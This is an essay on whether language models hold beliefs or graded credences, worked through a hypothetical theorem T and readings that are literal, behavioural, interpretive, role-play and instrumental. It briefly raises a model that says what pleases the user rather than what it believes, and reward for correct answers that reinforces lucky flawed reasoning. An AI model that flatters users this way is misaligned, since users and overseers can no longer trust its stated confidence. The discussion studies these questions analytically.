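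The other challenge is that models memorise answers and apply shallow shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein's best counterexample is a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic. At first the network got every training example right but did badly on new sums, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data it also did well on new sums, and the researchers found that it was placing the numbers on a circle and adding by moving around it. The "statistical pattern" it had learned was a method of calculation. By contrast, some researchers think that a model trained on the board game Othello relies on thousands of narrow rules.

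A third challenge is that text-only models have no contact with the things their words are about. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a causal chain runs from cats to text about cats to a model's activations. The challenge is weaker still in mathematics. Nobody has seen or touched a prime number, so requiring that sort of contact for belief would also cast doubt on whether mathematicians believe theorems.

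None of this shows that the representations come in degrees. Keeling and Street point out that activations could carry information about truth without containing beliefs. For example, a model's desires might happen to be stronger for true claims. The most relevant evidence in Goldstein and Levinstein's survey comes from Adam Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. Goldstein and Levinstein describe these as, in effect, the network's credences.

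A network can therefore learn to represent graded probabilities. The hidden states those probabilities concern vary from one sequence to the next, so the network can learn how often each state occurs with a given pattern. The theorem T is true in every case, so there is no comparable variation to learn from. A network trained on text could represent how often authors assert sentences like T, but that is a probability about what authors assert, not about whether T is true. Keeling and Street concluded in 2024 that models plausibly have credences but that the evidence was inconclusive, and for theorems that still seems right.

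### Does training on checked answers make a model aim at truth?

Hofweber and colleagues think that a state must do more than carry information and have causal influence to be a belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs about it. They argue that belief is distinguished by its standard of correctness. Someone who believes that she is the head chef of a French restaurant when she isn't has a defective belief, but nothing has gone wrong if she only imagines it.

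Pretraining selects internal states for predicting text, so it sets a standard other than truth. Suppose many web pages contain the mistaken claim that 0.999… does not equal 1. A state that represents this mistake would help a model predict those pages, so it would meet pretraining's standard. Even an elaborate internal model of the world would be there to help with prediction, and a simple false one might do better than a complicated true one. Herrmann and Levinstein's point about evolution doesn't answer this argument, because Hofweber and colleagues accept that a model may track the truth as a means to prediction but deny that this makes truth the standard for its states. Keeling and Street's literal reading doesn't require truth to be the standard, so a state could count as a credence for them but not as a belief for Hofweber and colleagues.

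Later training can add the missing standard by rewarding truthful answers, though Hofweber and colleagues admit that people can reward only what they believe to be true. Mathematics appears to avoid this weakness because a program can compare an answer with a key or check a proof, and a model can't earn that reward by flattering anyone.

However, a reward for correct answers isn't quite the same as a standard of truth. Because the reward depends only on the output, the flawed derivation that reached 16,796 by guessing from the first three Catalan numbers would get the same reward as a sound one. Training therefore also strengthens habits that produce correct answers only by luck. And on the training problems, the true answers are also the ones the checker accepts, so the reward alone can't determine whether a state has the function of tracking truth or the checker's acceptance.

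This difficulty also arises in biology for philosophers who explain what a state represents by what it was selected for. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of toads, which have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Evolution favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies, but on the account Goldstein and Levinstein describe, the states represent small, dark, moving objects rather than flies. By analogy, a model trained with Lean might have states whose function is to mark what Lean will accept. Suppose the invented conjecture G is true but has no proof. A state that marks G as "no" is then wrong if its function is to track truth, but right if its function is to track provability.

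It is also unclear whether the standard extends to claims that nobody checked. In principle it can, just as an eye's function includes seeing scenes that earlier animals never saw. But the model would have to use the same internal state for both checked and unchecked claims. A model might have one set of states for solving competition problems and another for discussing conjectures, and the reward for checked answers would then have shaped only the first. If such a model had assigned a 75% probability in September 2026 to the matrix multiplication exponent being 2, the number could have come from states shaped by researchers' prose and human ratings.

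Credences raise a further difficulty, because a reward for right answers does not depend on the model's confidence. Such a reward could make truth the standard for a verdict, but it sets no standard for whether a credence should be 0.70 or 0.95. A reward based on the Brier score does, but the experiments that used one applied it mostly to the model's confidence in its own answers. The argument of Hofweber and colleagues is therefore most convincing for plain beliefs about the kinds of mathematics that programs have checked, and gives less support to attributing to a model a credence of 0.70 in an open conjecture.

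### What can behaviour show?

The behavioural reading comes from decision theory. Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, exactly one set of probabilities represents the agent as maximising expected utility. On this reading, the probabilities summarise the agent's choices and don't cause them. Keeling and Street think few language model researchers attribute credences in this sense, because they usually cite stated confidence and answer frequencies as evidence, and hardly ever cite consistent choices.

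Theorems are also a problem for the behavioural reading. Savage treats an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If a theorem T is true in every state, a ticket that pays $1 if T is true pays $1 in every state, so buying the ticket is the same act as accepting $1. No assignment of probabilities to the states can then represent an agent who values the ticket at 70 cents. A behavioural credence of 0.70 in T makes sense only if T is false in some of the states, as in Hacking's proposal.

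The interpretive reading attributes beliefs and goals together, based on everything a system does, including what it says. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder's own experiments outside mathematics provide evidence of this kind. Besides predicting answers of a type they had already fitted, they fitted their statistical model to choices described in two ways and predicted choices described in a third, then did the same across three subject areas. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable language models and became much worse for weaker ones.

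Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about beliefs and desires than about representations. Agents that write software form plans, run tests and revise their plans when the tests fail, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. But users supply the goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires, since a small change in a prompt can change what a model does. They suggest two replies but leave the question open. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a single agent might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it doesn't believe.

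The second reply would make credences harder to measure. If a model says what pleases the user, neither its stated confidence nor its "yes" answers reveal what it believes.

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that the interpretive reading ascribes too many mental states to AI systems. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models lack. If so, a printed "70%" is not a report of anything, although a reader might still learn something from it. Goldstein and Levinstein treat whether a model's words have meaning as a separate question from whether it has beliefs. Someone who pronounces French sentences without knowing French still has beliefs, whatever the sentences mean when she says them. But a lack of intentions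 would also be a problem for an interpretation that explains behaviour by beliefs and plans. On the other side, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) criticises arguments meant to debunk the attribution of minds to language models.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. The distinction matters a great deal in mathematics. A number theorist who writes a paper that assumes the Riemann hypothesis accepts it for the length of the paper, whatever her credence. Acceptance guides what a person writes and has to be fairly consistent, so a researcher using a probe could easily mistake it for belief. Friedman and Duede propose to tell the two apart by changing the situation, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts,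 while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Their objection is to methods that examine only a model's internals, and it leaves open whether models have beliefs.

### Whose credence is it?

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing a chatbot's behaviour as role-play. On this reading, even the usual helpful assistant is a character, and "it is 70% sure of T" resembles "Hamlet suspects his uncle", which can be true of the character even though the actor suspects nobody.

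Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B take on 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, and wrote false statements that each persona would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They then applied truth probes, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

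With a detailed prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time, but prompting changed the probe readings little. Further training on 300 answers written in character moved the readings for false statements only 0.05 towards "true", and the model defended those statements against a challenge 14.2% of the time. A more intensive method, which trains a character's voice and outlook into the model, moved the readings 0.124, and the model defended the statements 62.3% of the time. Adopting a role can therefore have little effect on what the model represents, or can change it to some extent. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with theorems, such as by asking a model to play a specialist who is sure that a false conjecture is true.

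In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a position between role-play and interpretation. On this view, a user talks to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Chalmers defines quasi-belief exactly as interpretivists define belief, but as a stipulation and not as a theory of what belief is (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). By extension, a model could have a quasi-credence of 0.70 in T within one conversation, and researchers could test this without first settling whether it has a real credence.

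### One theorem, three kinds of behaviour

The stated 70% for theorem T is consistent with the 95 "true" answers, since a model that is 70% sure of T does best to answer "true" whenever it has to choose. Smolin and Wilder's equation shows how a few "false" answers could still occur. If the model switches from "false" to "true" at a credence of 0.50, the odds of "true" are (0.7/0.3)^β. When β is 3.5, the odds are 19.4 to 1, so the model answers "true" about 95% of the time.

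On the literal reading, the three kinds of behaviour don't determine how many credences there are. One state of strength 0.70 might produce all of them, with the model writing the proof only because it was asked to. Or the request for a proof might lead the model to write an argument that lowers its confidence in T, so its credence is different in that conversation. Or each response might come from a separate process, with no graded state behind any of them. Only evidence from inside the model, together with tests of what the state does, could distinguish these possibilities.

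On the behavioural reading, the same facts show little about the model's credence. Saying "70%" doesn't establish a credence, because it isn't a choice between options with known payoffs. Choosing "true" shows only a credence above 0.50, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and writing the proof shows only that the model prefers complying to refusing. Bets would be more informative. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if T is true. If the model buys it at 69 cents and refuses it at 71, and its other choices are consistent, the model has a single credence in T, between 0.69 and 0.71. If it also pays 69 cents for a matching ticket on not-T, no assignment of probabilities fits its choices.

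An interpreter would probably start by attributing to the model a single credence in T of about 0.70, plus the goals of answering correctly and doing what users ask. That explains all three kinds of behaviour and predicts that if a user asks about T after the false proof, the model should still say about 70% or warn that the proof may be wrong. If it instead says 10% and uses not-T in further arguments, the better interpretation is that its credence in T is low in that conversation and 0.70 in the first.

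On the role-play reading, the answer depends on how many characters the model plays. There might be only one, an assistant with a single credence who gives an honest estimate, chooses a verdict and then writes out a proof it doesn't believe as an exercise. If the request for a proof instead leads the model to play a second character, who is convinced that T is false, then the two characters have different credences. The model itself need not have any credence.

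On the instrumental reading, T has a stated confidence of 0.70 and an answer frequency of 0.95, and there is no credence beyond these two scores. Both scores can be calibrated, because they place T in different groups of claims. 70% of the claims with that stated confidence can be true while 95% of the claims with that answer frequency are true. Someone who wants to use the scores should look up how often claims with both scores are true, which might be 85%.

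| Reading | Credences in T | What would decide the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | One, several or none | Whether a graded inner state causes the behaviour, and whether it changes between conversations |
| Behavioural | Not yet determined; one or none | Bets on T and not-T at different prices |
| Interpretive | Probably one; several if the false proof changes later behaviour | What the model does after writing the proof |
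| Role-play | One for each character with an opinion of T | Whether the same character appears throughout |
| Instrumental | None, but two scores | How often claims with the same scores are true |
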